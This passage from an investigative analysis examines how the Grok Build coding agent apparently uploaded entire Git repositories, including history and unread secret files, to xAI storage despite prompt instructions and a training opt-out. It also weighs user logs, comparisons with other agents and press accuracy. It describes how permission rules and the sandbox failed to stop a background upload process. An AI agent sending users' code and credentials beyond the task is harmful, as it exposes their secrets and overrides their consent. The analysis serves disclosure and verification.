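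The Hacker News advises anyone who used the tool to replace every credential that the agent read or that appeared in a tracked file or anywhere in the Git history. Rewriting the history after an upload doesn't help, because xAI's copy stays the same. Even if xAI deletes its copy, Axios points out, the information may already have been exposed. The Hacker News adds that repositories can also contain customer data and proprietary code, which a developer can't replace like a password.

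### Tracked files and everything else

The two bundles prove that Grok Build uploaded tracked files with their history, but they can't show what it did with ignored or untracked files. The Hacker News correctly writes that an ignored file that was never committed "stayed out of the bundle", but this follows from the file format, not from a test. Such a file could still have reached xAI if the agent opened it during a task.

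Some of Cereblab's evidence also weakly suggests that Grok Build packed files from outside Git. An archive like `after_codebase.tar.gz` can hold any file on the disk, and the addresses in `metadata.json` continue with `repo_changes_dedup/v2/supplemental/`, which might refer to uncommitted edits. But these are only names and could mean something else.

The planted file must have been in a commit, since it was in the bundle, but Cereblab doesn't describe committing it. Cereblab probably did, but Grok Build may instead have made a temporary commit of the folder before packing it, as some tools do to take a snapshot. In that case, a bundle could include files that the developer had never chosen to track. The dates and messages of the four commits would show which happened, but Cereblab's analysis doesn't list them.

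While the uploads were running, the researcher could easily have tested this directly by planting one canary in a tracked file, one in an untracked file and one in an ignored file, running the agent once, and unpacking everything it sent. Without such a test, the best evidence about files outside Git comes from users. Willison quotes one who said they saw SSH keys (login keys for other computers) among the files uploaded from a home directory.

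### Why the instruction didn't stop the upload

People often try to protect a file from a coding agent by telling the agent not to open it, and the control run suggests that this works for the model channel. The model receives the instruction and outputs no request to read the file, so the program never adds the file's text to the conversation.

Ordinary code inside Grok Build does the uploading, without involving the model, and it packs the folder whatever the prompt says. The messages "collecting workspace files" and "spawning background coordinator", which Cereblab found in the program file, fit a process that runs alongside the conversation. In the 12 GB session, the uploads continued while xAI's server was refusing requests to the model.

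Permission rules have the same limit. *Enterprise Deployments*, xAI's guide for business customers, last updated on 16 June 2026, says they control "which tool calls the model can execute". A tool call is a request from the model to do something such as open a file or run a command. A rule against reading `.env` would have kept the agent from opening the file, but it would not have affected a process that never makes a tool call. This is an inference from xAI's description of the rules, since Cereblab tested only the instruction in the prompt.

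Grok Build also has a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what the program can do, regardless of the model's output. According to *Enterprise Deployments*, it is off by default. Its strictest standard profile still lets the program read its working folder, which is the repository. This profile blocks network connections only on Linux and only for programs that Grok Build starts, so Grok Build itself could still have reached the server that accepted the uploads.

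A user can write a custom sandbox profile that denies access to a particular folder, but even that might not have kept a committed file private. Git stores a second copy in the repository's hidden `.git` folder, so blocking the folder containing `secrets.env` would still have left the committed version where Grok Build could read it. Cereblab ran no tests with the sandbox on.

### What "Improve the model" governs

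Many users would have looked for protection in their account settings on grok.com, where xAI offers an "Improve the model" switch under Settings > Data. Cereblab turned it off before the run on `cereblab_api`, but Grok Build still uploaded the repository.

The switch concerns what xAI may do with data after receiving it. *Provision record*, from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes the clause behind the switch, under which users can choose whether xAI may use their content "to improve our products and services and train our models". The clause contains no promise that the content will stay on the user's computer. Cereblab adds that the choice applies only to future data, so opting out doesn't withdraw anything xAI has already collected.

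A server flag controlled the upload. With "Improve the model" off, the server's reply to a request for settings, at the address `/v1/settings`, still included these lines:

```
"trace_upload_enabled": true,
"upload_enabled": true,
"session_registry_enabled": true
```

The first line matters most because it shows that opting out of training had not changed the server's instruction about uploading. The recovered bundle shows that Grok Build then did upload. Either piece of evidence would be weaker alone, since a setting can be on without having any effect, and an upload could date from before the user opted out.

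The evidence shows that turning the switch off didn't stop the upload. It doesn't establish Cereblab's broader conclusion that the switch "makes no difference". Cereblab's example with the switch on is the 12 GB session, which used a different repository and a free account, so no two runs differ only in this setting. xAI may also have marked data from users who had opted out, to keep it out of training, and a recording made on the user's computer couldn't reveal that.

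TNW misdescribes the switch as a privacy toggle "supposed to prevent data transmission". The Hacker News more accurately separates the control over training from the control over uploading, but slightly overstates the case by adding that users could see only the first. Grok Build also had the local setting for session traces and another called `disable_codebase_upload`, though neither was where someone worried about their data would normally look.

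xAI drew the same distinction itself in the passages it added to its security FAQ after the disclosure. The October version, from SpaceXSI, covers a web product called Build mode as well as the terminal tool. In Build mode, the company keeps users' sessions so that they can go on developing their apps later. The "improve the model" switch decides only whether it may also use those sessions for improvements. For the terminal tool, the FAQ describes a separate choice about keeping code, which users can make with the `/privacy` command.

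### What users had been told

A new user in June would probably have started with xAI's Getting Started page, which survives as Tech Dev Notes' *pages/build/overview.md* (2026). It gives the installation command, explains how to log in and suggests "Explain this repo" as a first prompt. It then covers scripts and the use of other models. It doesn't mention privacy, storage or uploads.

xAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Build*, puts more emphasis on control. Users can approve or rewrite the agent's plan before work begins, and they see every change to their files as a comparison of old and new text. These controls cover what the agent does to the project. The announcement doesn't mention copying the project to xAI, and a user who approved each step would not have been asked to approve the upload.

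xAI gave business customers more detail in *Enterprise Deployments*, which explains that Grok Build gathers the prompt and "file content" on the user's computer and sends them to xAI's server for the model. This accurately describes the model channel. The guide also recommends a configuration file that administrators can use to enforce policies "such as disabling telemetry". Telemetry usually means usage statistics, and the guide doesn't warn that it could include code. An administrator who disabled it as a routine precaution might have stopped the session traces without knowing they existed.

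The privacy policy is much broader. A second *Provision record* from ConductAtlas quotes the policy as allowing xAI to use content "to develop and improve our Service and to conduct research". xAI's addendum for European users lists each purpose with the kinds of data used for it, and includes "User Content" among the data needed to provide the service. ConductAtlas captured the wording in November 2026, so some phrases may differ from the July version, but Cereblab's July summary describes the same broad permission and opt-out.

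### Did xAI promise that code would not leave the computer?

TNW reports that xAI had marketed Grok Build with the claim "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session", but gives no source for the quotation. If the report is accurate, xAI made a specific false promise, which is much worse than leaving something out of a guide.

The claim isn't in the launch announcement, the Getting Started page or the guide for businesses. xAI contradicts it in the guide by stating that file content goes to its servers. xAI also couldn't have kept such a promise with a model that runs in the cloud.

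Similar wording appeared in the press when the tool came out. In May, DevOps.com's *xAI Enters the Coding Agent Race With Grok Build* described the tool as "local-first", "meaning no source code is transmitted to xAI's servers", without naming a source. On 16 May, Noqta's *xAI Grok Build* (2026) reported that code "is not transmitted to xAI servers during a session", which is very close to TNW's quotation. Noqta doesn't link to xAI either, and its article is unreliable about the product. It tells readers to install the program from an address on grok.com and set it up with `grok build init`, while xAI's instructions use an address on x.ai and the command `grok`.

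Other writers attributed the claim to xAI. On the same day, Vaughan (2026), citing DevOps.com, wrote in *Grok Build Enters the Ring* that Grok Build "claims a local-first architecture" in which nothing goes to xAI's servers. Another May article, Pasquale Pillitteri's *Grok Build: xAI's Agentic Coding CLI Takes On Claude Code*, gives a milder version, in which xAI insisted in its launch materials that it would not receive the code "in full", that the model would get only the snippets it needed, and that files on the ignore list would stay out by default. Pillitteri gives no link for this, but warns that checking it would require recording the traffic.

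These articles share so much wording that they may have a common source, possibly from xAI. The announcement now on xAI's site addresses SuperGrok and X Premium Plus subscribers, who got access only on 25 May, so the company must have revised it after the launch on 14 May. An earlier version, or a post by an employee, might have contained the promise. Without such a document, TNW's statement is unsupported, and the quotation attributed to xAI most likely began as a phrase in the trade press. Some developers may well have installed Grok Build because they had read that it kept code local, even if xAI never made that claim.

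### The argument that the terms covered it

Cereblab anticipates the reply that users had already agreed to the upload because the terms allowed it. On this view, xAI discloses in its policy that it may use people's content to improve its products, it offers an opt-out, and anyone who uses a cloud service knows that data goes to the cloud.

Cereblab acknowledges the disclosure but says that permission to use data for training doesn't disclose this particular mechanism. A developer could read the whole policy and still expect xAI to receive only the files the agent had opened, because that is how the tool appears to work. They would not have learned from the policy about the copy of the entire repository, or about the bucket where xAI kept it.

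The answer is persuasive about what users knew. Whether the terms permitted the upload is a separate, legal question that depends partly on what counts as a user's content. The phrase easily covers a prompt or an attached file, but it is harder to apply to `never_read_canary.txt`, which the user had not submitted and had told the agent to leave alone. The opt-out weakens the defense further. If the company's justification for collecting repositories was improving its products, it did not cover a user who had refused that use, yet in Cereblab's test the repository still went to xAI.

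## Checks by other people and comparison with other coding agents

All the captured uploads described so far come from one researcher using one Mac. Other people had little time to repeat the tests, because Cereblab's findings began to spread on 12 July and the server flag for uploads was off by the next day. Most could only examine the program and the logs already on their computers. None of the checks below includes an uploaded repository that a reader can open.

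### Hari's session without tool calls

The closest thing to a replication of Cereblab's finding is an X post by a researcher called Hari (@hrkrshnn), quoted in King of Computer Media's *Grok Build caught secretly transferring code* (2026). Hari had reverse-engineered Grok Build, working out what it does without its source code, and wrote on 13 July that "in a controlled session with zero tool-calls, it uploaded the complete codebase".

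Cereblab told the agent not to open any files but didn't report checking whether it had opened any. If Hari's description of a session without tool calls is accurate, the model cannot have requested any file in that session, which addresses this small gap in Cereblab's test.

But the quoted post contains no request log, status code or captured file, so it supports the finding only as a second person's statement that the upload happened. King of Computer Media also treats Hari's post and Cereblab's analysis as one report, although Hari describes separate work.

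### The 339 queued uploads in wetlink's log

Grok Build keeps a record of its own activity in `~/.grok/logs/unified.jsonl`, a text file with one event per line. The GitHub user wetlink, whose copy of 0.2.93 had the same fingerprint as the tested one, searched this file and described the result in a comment under Cereblab's analysis. It contained 339 events named `repo_state.upload.enqueued`. Anyone who used the tool can count such events with a command like this:

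```
$ grep -c repo_state.upload.enqueued ~/.grok/logs/unified.jsonl
```

The 339 events came from four repositories. According to wetlink, Grok Build queued archives of the project as it was before and after each turn of the conversation. If every turn produced both archives, the log covers about 170 turns, an average of a little over 40 per repository.

Wetlink's log adds to Cereblab's tests with evidence from another person's machine, covering sessions from before wetlink had taken any steps to block uploads. It also shows that the code for the archive `after_codebase.tar.gz`, which Cereblab knew only as a name inside the program, ran at least as far as the queue.

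However, "enqueued" means only that Grok Build had put an archive in line to be sent. The program might then have sent the archive or dropped it, and the emptied upload folder that misled Cereblab left the same two possibilities open. To show that any one of the 339 archives reached xAI, wetlink would have needed a recording of the request and the server's reply. Many probably did arrive, since xAI's server accepted every storage request in the 12 GB session, but the log can't show how many.

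Wetlink did withdraw another claim the same day, about which local settings stop the uploads. That correction didn't affect the log count.

In one of the logged sessions, the "repository" was a user's entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents, photos, login keys and most of their projects. A new terminal window normally opens there, so a user can easily start the agent in the home directory by typing `grok` without first moving to a project folder.

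Wetlink doesn't say what the home-directory archive contained or whether Git was tracking that folder, which some developers set up to manage their configuration files. If Git wasn't tracking it, Grok Build couldn't have made a Git bundle of it and would have needed another format, such as the compressed archives named in the log. The session is therefore one of the better hints that Grok Build also packed files outside Git. But the upload was only queued, and it might have failed because a home directory can be very large.

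Two more users told a news site that they had checked their logs and seen what they believed were uploads of their private repositories, according to The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*. The Stack doesn't name them, so either could be someone who had posted publicly. If they read the same log file as wetlink, their evidence has the same limit.

On 14 July, Hari published a Python script that searches the local logs for queued uploads and for events named `repo_state.upload.start`, as King of Computer Media reports. Users can run it to find out which repositories Grok Build had selected, and therefore which passwords to change first. An empty result is less informative if the user has deleted old logs or reinstalled the operating system.

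### Reports of uploaded keys and personal files

Willison quotes a user who ran Grok Build in their home directory and reported watching it upload their SSH keys, their password manager database, and personal files such as photos and videos. A passphrase may protect an SSH key, and a password manager usually encrypts its database, so a thief might also need the passphrase or master password.

Willison doesn't say how the user saw the upload. It could have been through a log entry, a list of files in the upload folder or a recording of the traffic, and some of these would be much stronger evidence than others. The account is plausible given wetlink's home-directory session, but it is weaker evidence than wetlink's log because it includes no count, event name or version number.

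CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, describes a user whose whole user directory was uploaded, including SSH keys and a password database. King of Computer Media mentions the same two kinds of file but refers to "users" in the plural. These two accounts and the one above are probably all repeating one person's post, so they should count as one report.

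In a reply to Musk quoted by Gergely, Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, guessed that xAI's storage "must have petabytes of code repos from us". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, which would take about 180,000 sessions as large as the recorded part of Cereblab's 12 GB session, or 6.6 billion uploads the size of the `cereblab_api` bundle. The Hacker News noted that xAI had not said how many users were affected, so Eklund's guess can't be checked against the company's figures.

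### Upload code inside the program

Several people looked for the upload code in the program itself. The user Dhravya had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, examine it and reported below Cereblab's analysis that uploading the whole codebase was built in and on by default. Another researcher, Ara (@arafatkatze), found the bucket's name, the filename `after_codebase.tar.gz` and the setting `disable_codebase_upload` in the program, according to King of Computer Media. Ara's copy carried Apple's notarization, meaning its developer had submitted it to Apple for an automated malware check, so it is very unlikely that someone had tampered with it.

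The name `disable_codebase_upload` is good evidence that the upload was intentional, because programmers don't write an off switch for something they don't know the program does. But the same code can be present in a program that never uploads anything because the switch is off. The Hacker News mentions a separate analysis of version 0.2.99, which found the upload code still present but disabled by the server flag. Dhravya's summary also describes the upload as controlled by server settings, so "default" here means the default xAI had chosen at the time.

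Ara also wrote that Grok Build would upload a file even if the user had denied the agent permission to read it. This agrees with what xAI's documentation implies about permission rules, but the quoted part of the post only describes the mechanism and doesn't describe a test of it.

The source code that xAI published in mid-July can't show what version 0.2.93 did. Each build carries the identifier of the commit it was made from, which for 0.2.93 is `f00f96316d4b`. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source — What Exactly Was Opened?* (2026), an independent review by yage.ai, points out that this commit is missing from the public history. Nobody outside xAI can therefore compare the code from before and after the incident. The review found that the commit for the official version 0.2.102 is also missing.

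### Cereblab's comparison with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini

A commenter on Cereblab's analysis assumed that Grok Build was unusual and asked for the same test on other tools. If every coding agent uploaded whole repositories to its provider, the problem would not be specific to xAI.

Cereblab compared Grok Build with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini tool on an idle test, in which the agent has no real work to do, and a realistic task. It checked whether the data each tool sent included a repository bundle. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no bundle. Gemini sent none in the idle test but reached a usage quota before finishing the realistic task. King of Computer Media adds that the test conditions were the same for each tool. Neither article gives the number of runs, the tool versions or the prompts.

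The Gemini run did not finish, so it does not show that Gemini refrains from uploading repositories. An agent might, for instance, pack a project only after changing a file, which a test with an idle agent would miss.

CBINEWS summarizes the difference as one between opening individual files and collecting the whole repository. On a small project, an agent used for long enough may send the provider most of the code, but it has to open each file to do so, and it doesn't normally open every old version in the Git history. Grok Build sent both the history and a file it hadn't read in response to a prompt that asked for one word.

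### A second comparison in October

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an editorial on a website that describes itself as "machine-run", reports a later test of the same three tools and describes its method in more detail. The site names the AI model Claude Opus 5 as the judge of the piece. Anthropic makes both that model and one of the tested tools, so the result would be more convincing if a person with no connection to the companies reproduced it.

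| Tool | Version | Runs | Canaries found | Git bundles found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.270 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex | 0.147.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0.55.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The test used canaries in four places and the same kind of prompt as Cereblab's. It also searched each request for the signature of a Git bundle, which is the fixed line of text at the start of the file (`# v2 git bundle` in the usual format).

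Both searches can miss a compressed archive like `after_codebase.tar.gz`, because compression hides any canaries and the archive has no bundle signature. A search of this kind could therefore have missed Grok Build's own queued archives.

The Stochastic Parrot partly covers this by reporting on large requests that were not part of the conversation with the model. It found only one kind, about 400 KB of usage measurements that Codex sent to an OpenAI address, which contained the names of the measurements and no file content. A size check works well for a big project but would miss a copy of a small one like `cereblab_auth`, whose complete repository took up less than 32 KB.

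The editorial's claim covers only one prompt, one machine and default settings. Its test also doesn't replace the realistic task that Gemini failed to finish in July, because the prompt forbade reading.

### Why a few clean runs prove less than one capture

One recovered bundle is enough to prove that Grok Build uploaded a repository, however many later runs show no upload. A recording that shows no upload proves only that none was detected during that run.

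If a tool uploaded the repository in a random one in five sessions, three runs would all miss it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, three runs with no upload can't rule out an upload rate as high as 63 percent.

Uploads depend on the account, the version, the size of the project and the server flags. Repeating a run on the same machine changes none of these, so every run can miss an upload that would happen under other conditions. On 13 July, for example, Cereblab ran the unchanged Grok Build 0.2.93 six more times and recorded no storage uploads, according to The Hacker News. Someone testing the tool for the first time that day would have found no sign that it uploaded more than its rivals.

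The comparison more strongly supports the claim that a coding agent can work without copying the repository, because a single example is enough to show this. Claude Code and Codex sent no bundle in Cereblab's comparison, and only Gemini is reported to have been cut off during the realistic task. That is fairly good evidence that xAI chose to upload the repository and did not technically need to.

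The evidence that the other tools never do anything similar is much weaker. Gergely writes that Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI have "never violated user trust this way", but that goes beyond what either comparison showed, and neither included OpenCode. Gergely also points out that Codex's code is public, so an upload function would be visible in it. That makes hiding one riskier, but someone would still have to find it among the 950,933 lines of Rust that Willison counted in the Codex repository, and confirm that the installed program matches the published code.

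### Cursor's index and the possible reasons for a full upload

The most obvious technical reason to process a whole project is search. An index of the whole project helps an agent quickly find the few files that matter in a large codebase. Gergely argues that indexing doesn't require xAI to keep the code, and gives Cursor as an example.

Gergely says Cursor indexes the project on the user's computer, creates embeddings and sends them to its server. An embedding is a list of numbers calculated from a piece of text so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "where do we check passwords?" can then find a function called `verify_login`, even if the function doesn't contain the word "password". The server compares the numbers and, according to Gergely, stores none of the code.

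This describes Cursor's design, not its recorded traffic. Another commenter asked Cereblab to test Cursor, but neither comparison above included it. Still, the argument about indexing doesn't depend on Cursor alone. An index for finding current code doesn't need a password that someone deleted a year ago, so search can't explain why Grok Build sent the Git history.

xAI has given only a partial reason. Willison had seen no official explanation by 15 July, although Musk had posted that it was "helpful for debugging issues if we can retain some amount of data". Gergely replies that a project's history and its `.env` files are of no use for debugging, and that xAI took far more than "some amount".

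That reply is a little too strong. An engineer trying to reproduce a failed session may well need the files as they were, and the history too if the agent had been running Git commands. Debugging doesn't explain why xAI needed copies from sessions where nothing had gone wrong, or why it didn't ask the user first. Gergely also seems to accept debugging as the likely origin of the uploads, and ends the article by guessing that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier.

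The archives in wetlink's log fit this guess. Copies of the project from before and after each turn would let an engineer see what the agent had changed. Together with the user's request, they would also make a useful example for training a coding model, and Gergely concedes that Git history could help with training. The archive names fit both purposes equally well.

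## How the disclosure spread, and how accurately it was reported

By Wednesday 15 July, news sites had reported Cereblab's analysis in English, Turkish and Chinese. Many of the articles drew on one another, so the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how many people had checked the finding.

### When Cereblab published

Sources give different publication dates for the analysis. Cereblab dated the original text only "July 2026" and put an update dated 14 July at the top of the page.

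The earliest date appears in Hyrax's *Grok Build CLI Uploaded Your Entire Git Repo to xAI* (2026), a company blog post, and in ThreatCluster's *Grok Build CLI Exposes User Data by Uploading Entire Git Repositories* (2026), a machine-written summary of several news stories. The Verge's *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* gives the latest. A follow-up article in The Register, a technology news site, gives a date between the two. Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week* quotes that article at length.

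| Date | Source | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 10 July | Hyrax, ThreatCluster | The date itself |
| Saturday 11 July | The Stack | "on Saturday" |
| 11 or 12 July | Axios | "over the weekend" |
| Sunday 12 July | The Register (in Slashdot), CBINEWS, TNW | "Sunday", or the date itself |
| Monday 13 July | The Verge | "on Monday" |

The Verge's Monday date for the publication is almost certainly too late. In a statement that Slashdot reproduces, xAI says it stopped keeping users' data by default "starting on July 12th", a Sunday, in response to feedback. If that date is right, complaints had reached the company by then. The Verge may have confused the publication with Cereblab's repeat tests, which took place on Monday and which The Verge's article describes in its next sentence.

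Friday is possible, but the evidence is thin. ThreatCluster credits the date to The Register, which wrote "Sunday" in its follow-up. ThreatCluster's other dates are unreliable too. It says users confirmed the uploads on 10 July, but the earliest dated confirmation under the analysis, from wetlink, is from 13 July. It dates the server change to 14 July, but wetlink had found the flag off a day earlier.

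One captured request names the model `grok-4.5`, which xAI released on 8 July, so Cereblab probably recorded it then or later. To publish by Friday, 10 July, Cereblab would have had to finish most of the tests and the write-up in about two days.

The evidence best supports Sunday 12 July as the date the findings became widely known. The Register used the word "publicized", so Cereblab could have posted the page a day or two earlier with few people noticing.

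Cereblab also rewrote the analysis as the evidence improved. In the current text, it describes recovering the unread file as closing "the one open gap", so any version published before then would have contained weaker evidence. Some of the dates may therefore belong to different versions. GitHub stores such pages as Git repositories, and the commit log would show when Cereblab saved the first version.

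### Comments and replies on 13 July

The first comment under the analysis listed environment variables and lines for Grok Build's configuration file that were meant to turn the uploads off. On 13 July wetlink tested these settings and warned that Grok Build ignored two of the configuration lines, so adding them would only create "false confidence".

This was wrong, and wetlink corrected it the same day. Grok Build looks for these settings first in the environment variables, then in the configuration file, then in what xAI's server has sent. Wetlink had left the environment variables set while testing the file, so Grok Build used those instead. With the variables removed, both lines in the file worked.

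Hari's post on X about a session without tool calls appeared on the same Monday, as did xAI's first public replies, also on X. According to CBINEWS, the company posted a statement about its treatment of customer data, and two members of its technical staff, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, repeated the assurances to angry developers. Musk then replied to Milich, promising to delete the uploaded data. CBINEWS also reports that, several hours after xAI's first reply, Cereblab confirmed that the uploads had stopped.

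Several outlets put Musk's promise in their headlines, so it probably made the story interesting to people who don't use coding agents. On the evening of 14 July the Turkish site ShiftDelete.Net published *Grok Verileri Sızdırıyor* (Hasırcıoğlu, 2026), whose full headline translates as "Grok Is Leaking Data: Elon Musk Admitted It". The French site Developpez.com ended the headline of *L'agent IA de codage Grok Build de SpaceXAI transférait discrètement l'intégralité* with Musk's promise of a complete clean-up.

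The number of people who read any of this is unknown. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), a 17 July article that first appeared on the Chinese account of the technology publisher InfoQ, reports that Grok Build's source code received 12,100 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in the first 20 hours after xAI released it. The stars measure interest in the code, and many of the people who gave them may have had no interest in the uploads.

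### The Register's report and its descendants

The Register's first report was the source for much of the later coverage. It probably appeared on 14 July, though it may have gone up late on the 13th. ThreatCluster first picked up the group of stories that includes it at 14:06 UTC on the 14th.

The contents of The Register's article survive in other outlets' versions. The Verge names The Register as its source. CBINEWS names no source, but its article of 15 July is probably a translation or close paraphrase of The Register's, because both give the same Sunday date and include the remark that the attention had forced Musk, the company and its technical staff to respond.

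If CBINEWS did follow The Register, the report took from Cereblab the unredacted secrets, the one-word prompt, the recovered repository, the repeat on a second project and the comparison with other coding agents. It added the case of the user whose whole home directory had been uploaded, the exchange between developers and xAI's staff, and quotations from posts by xAI and Musk. It ended with Cereblab's objection that xAI was directing people to the `/privacy` command when the server flag was what had stopped the uploads. Cereblab also wrote that the correct default was off.

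The Register therefore didn't merely repeat the company's assurance. It set the assurance against the researcher's latest test, which many shorter reports left out.

The Verge's short version introduced two new problems. It says Grok Build uploaded "secrets deleted from history", when the danger was secrets deleted from the current files but still in the history. It also says Grok Build has "significantly more data retention" than tools like Claude Code, but Cereblab had compared what the tools sent. A recording made on a user's computer can't show how long each company keeps the data.

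The Verge, ThreatCluster, Slashdot and probably CBINEWS all relied on The Register, which relied on Cereblab for the technical evidence, so their articles do not independently confirm the finding. TNW is also misleading when it writes that the privacy toggle did nothing "according to multiple reports", because only Cereblab had recorded an upload with the toggle off.

### What Axios, The Hacker News and The Stack added

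Axios wrote for readers who may never have used a coding agent. Its most useful addition was a list of what xAI had not explained: how many users the uploads had affected, which versions of Grok Build had made them, how long xAI had stored the data, whether anyone had opened it, and how customers could check that it had been deleted. Cereblab recorded version 0.2.93 making the uploads, which answers a small part of the second question. The other questions concern what happened at xAI, which an outside researcher could not observe.

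Axios also compared the case with that of Anthropic, which had begun keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days, despite zero-data-retention agreements with several business customers. The comparison is fair in that other AI companies have also faced complaints about data, but Anthropic's rule concerned how long it kept what customers had sent to its models. The main complaint about Grok Build was that it uploaded files users had never asked it to send.

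The Axios headline says that SpaceXAI "wipes customer data", but the article's first sentence says that the company will delete it. As of 14 July, SpaceXAI had only promised the deletion, and Axios lists verification among the open questions.

The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026), also published on 14 July, is the most precise of the early reports. It refers to a single researcher and distinguishes the model channel from the storage channel. It also states that Cereblab had not claimed that xAI trained on the code, that staff had read it, or that Grok Build always collected ignored files.

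The Hacker News added to Cereblab's analysis by reporting that a developer, Peter Dedene, had seen the same change in the server flag on his own account, which meant that xAI hadn't switched off the uploads for Cereblab alone. It also pointed out that xAI had responded on X without publishing a security advisory or a note in the product's change log. A company that relies on such notices and doesn't follow Musk's posts could miss the response. The Hacker News also asked why xAI uploaded full repositories by default at all, a more basic question than those Axios had raised.

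It was less careful about the size tests, reporting that the upload "tracked total repo size" across Cereblab's four repositories without mentioning that only one of the four logs survives.

The Stack added reports from the two users who had checked their own logs. Its opening said the analysis was "suggesting" that Grok Build captured whole repositories. This was more cautious than necessary, because Cereblab had already recovered two of them.

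### One researcher and one measurement

Many articles, including The Verge's and The Register's follow-up, refer to "researchers", though both outlets also name Cereblab. Cereblab probably encouraged the plural by switching between "I" and "we". The plural is reasonable for the week as a whole, because wetlink, Hari and Ara had each examined the program or its logs, but it is wrong for the captured uploads, which all came from Cereblab.

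CyberInsider's *spacexai admits grok retained developer data in open source announcement* differs more from the original disclosure. It credits the reports to "security researchers" and to BlueDot News, which it describes as a Chinese technology publication, without making clear whether BlueDot tested anything or only covered the analysis. A reader would think BlueDot had also discovered the uploads.

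ThreatCluster reported single cases as multiple ones. It said "security researchers" had confirmed that "some uploads" were nearly 28,000 times larger than necessary, but one researcher had calculated that ratio for one session. It also said multiple users had reported that Grok Build uploaded their entire user directories, while CBINEWS, which seems to follow the same report by The Register, mentions one such user.

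These differences matter for judging how common the problem was. The coverage doesn't establish that there were several independent cases, which would suggest that uploads of this kind happened often. One person's home directory shows only that one may have happened.

### "The task needed 192 KB"

The most widely repeated error is about the 192 KB of model traffic in the 12 GB session. Axios and TNW describe it as what the coding task required, The Hacker News calls it "what the model needed", and Huxiu says the same in Chinese.

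Cereblab had not written this. The analysis only compares traffic on the two channels, and because the prompt is unknown, the session can't show what a coding task would have needed.

The reporters' version may have spread because it is easier to understand. They could have reported accurately, in almost as few words, that Grok Build sent 192 KB to the model and at least 5.1 GiB to storage.

### Which files Grok Build uploaded

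Cereblab's bundles contained tracked files and Git history, but several writers described a larger upload. Gergely told readers that Grok Build was uploading "all their local files in their working directories", then quoted Cereblab's summary: "every tracked file's content plus git history". The Decoder wrote "all files in a directory" in *xai open sources grok build on github after massive data breach*, and Willison wrote that running the tool in a folder could upload the entire folder.

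These writers may turn out to be right that Grok Build also uploaded files outside Git. Willison and The Decoder both mention a user who reported seeing a home directory uploaded. That report is enough to say that Grok Build may have done this, but Cereblab's recordings don't establish that it did.

Noqta made the clearest mistake. Its 15 July article lists "untracked files" among the things uploaded and attributes this to Cereblab's analysis, which does not report it. In May, the site had told readers that their code was not sent to xAI's servers.

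CBINEWS similarly presents a likely consequence as an observed result when it writes that the uploaded history contained keys deleted months earlier and that Cereblab reproduced this with a second repository. Cereblab reproduced the upload of a file the agent hadn't read, not of a deleted key. The warning to users was still sound.

Huxiu's summary confuses two versions of the program. Huxiu reported that xAI had disabled the upload code with a hard-coded error but could in theory turn uploading back on without updating the program. A change on the server could have restored uploads in build 0.2.99, but the upload function in the published source code returns an error whatever the server sends, so xAI would have to release a new version to restore them.

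### "Leak", "breach" and "unencrypted"

Hasırcıoğlu's headline, published a day after the uploads stopped, uses the Turkish verb for leaking in the present tense. The Decoder's title includes the phrase "massive data breach". In security reporting, a breach usually means that someone without permission got hold of data. Grok Build sent the repositories to a server that xAI runs, and the bucket it named also belonged to xAI. Cereblab found no sign that an outsider could open the bucket.

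A company that forbids its code to leave its network might reasonably call the upload a leak, whoever received the code, because the harm to that company occurs as soon as an employee's tool sends the repository out. But most readers of a headline about a breach will assume that criminals or strangers have the files, and they may look for the wrong signs of damage. One commenter under Cereblab's analysis alleges that private research and keys got out and that others used them, but the comment contains nothing connecting this to xAI's bucket.

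The Stack's word, "exfiltrating", more plausibly comes from Cereblab, which named its repository of test materials `grok-build-exfil-repro`. The term normally describes an intruder secretly copying data out of a system. It fits in that users weren't told about the uploads, but it also suggests theft. Whether the uploads were theft depends on xAI's intentions and what users had agreed to.

Developpez.com's description of its article says that xAI transferred the code "illegally" and collected it "by mistake". Cereblab established neither claim. Illegality is a legal conclusion that a traffic recording cannot prove, and the program's built-in off switch for the upload is evidence against a mistake. Some users still hoped for an innocent explanation. "This entire thing has to be a mistake... right?" one wrote under the analysis on 14 July.

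A different mistake appeared in discussions among programmers, one of whom passed on the settings from the first comment and warned that the codebase left the computer "unencrypted". The traffic was encrypted, and Cereblab had to decrypt it to read it. The writer may have misread "unredacted", which Cereblab used to describe the secrets. An unredacted password sent over an encrypted connection is hidden from a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network but readable by the company that receives it. How xAI protected the files in storage is unknown.

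### Training and storage

Cereblab's list of things its tests did not prove begins with whether xAI trained its models on the repositories. The Hacker News repeated this caveat, but other coverage made it easier to suspect that xAI had done so. TNW followed its account of the uploads with a reminder that Grok had used X users' data for training without consent. That history is relevant to how far people trust the company, but it isn't evidence about what happened to the code.

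A highly rated Slashdot comment began, "Stealing all that info is just for training purposes!" The writer was obviously joking, since the rest of the comment suggests lobotomizing employees who have read something confidential. A search result or automatic summary that included only the first line would make the joke look like an allegation.

Cereblab's original report claimed slightly too much about storage. It said the tests proved "transmission, acceptance, and storage", and The Hacker News repeated the phrase, but the surviving recordings prove only the first two. Later that week, xAI supplied most of the missing evidence by acknowledging in the statement on Slashdot that it had retained data by default. An article that said "stored" on 14 July was therefore probably right, though on weaker evidence than its readers would have assumed.

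### The OECD's entry

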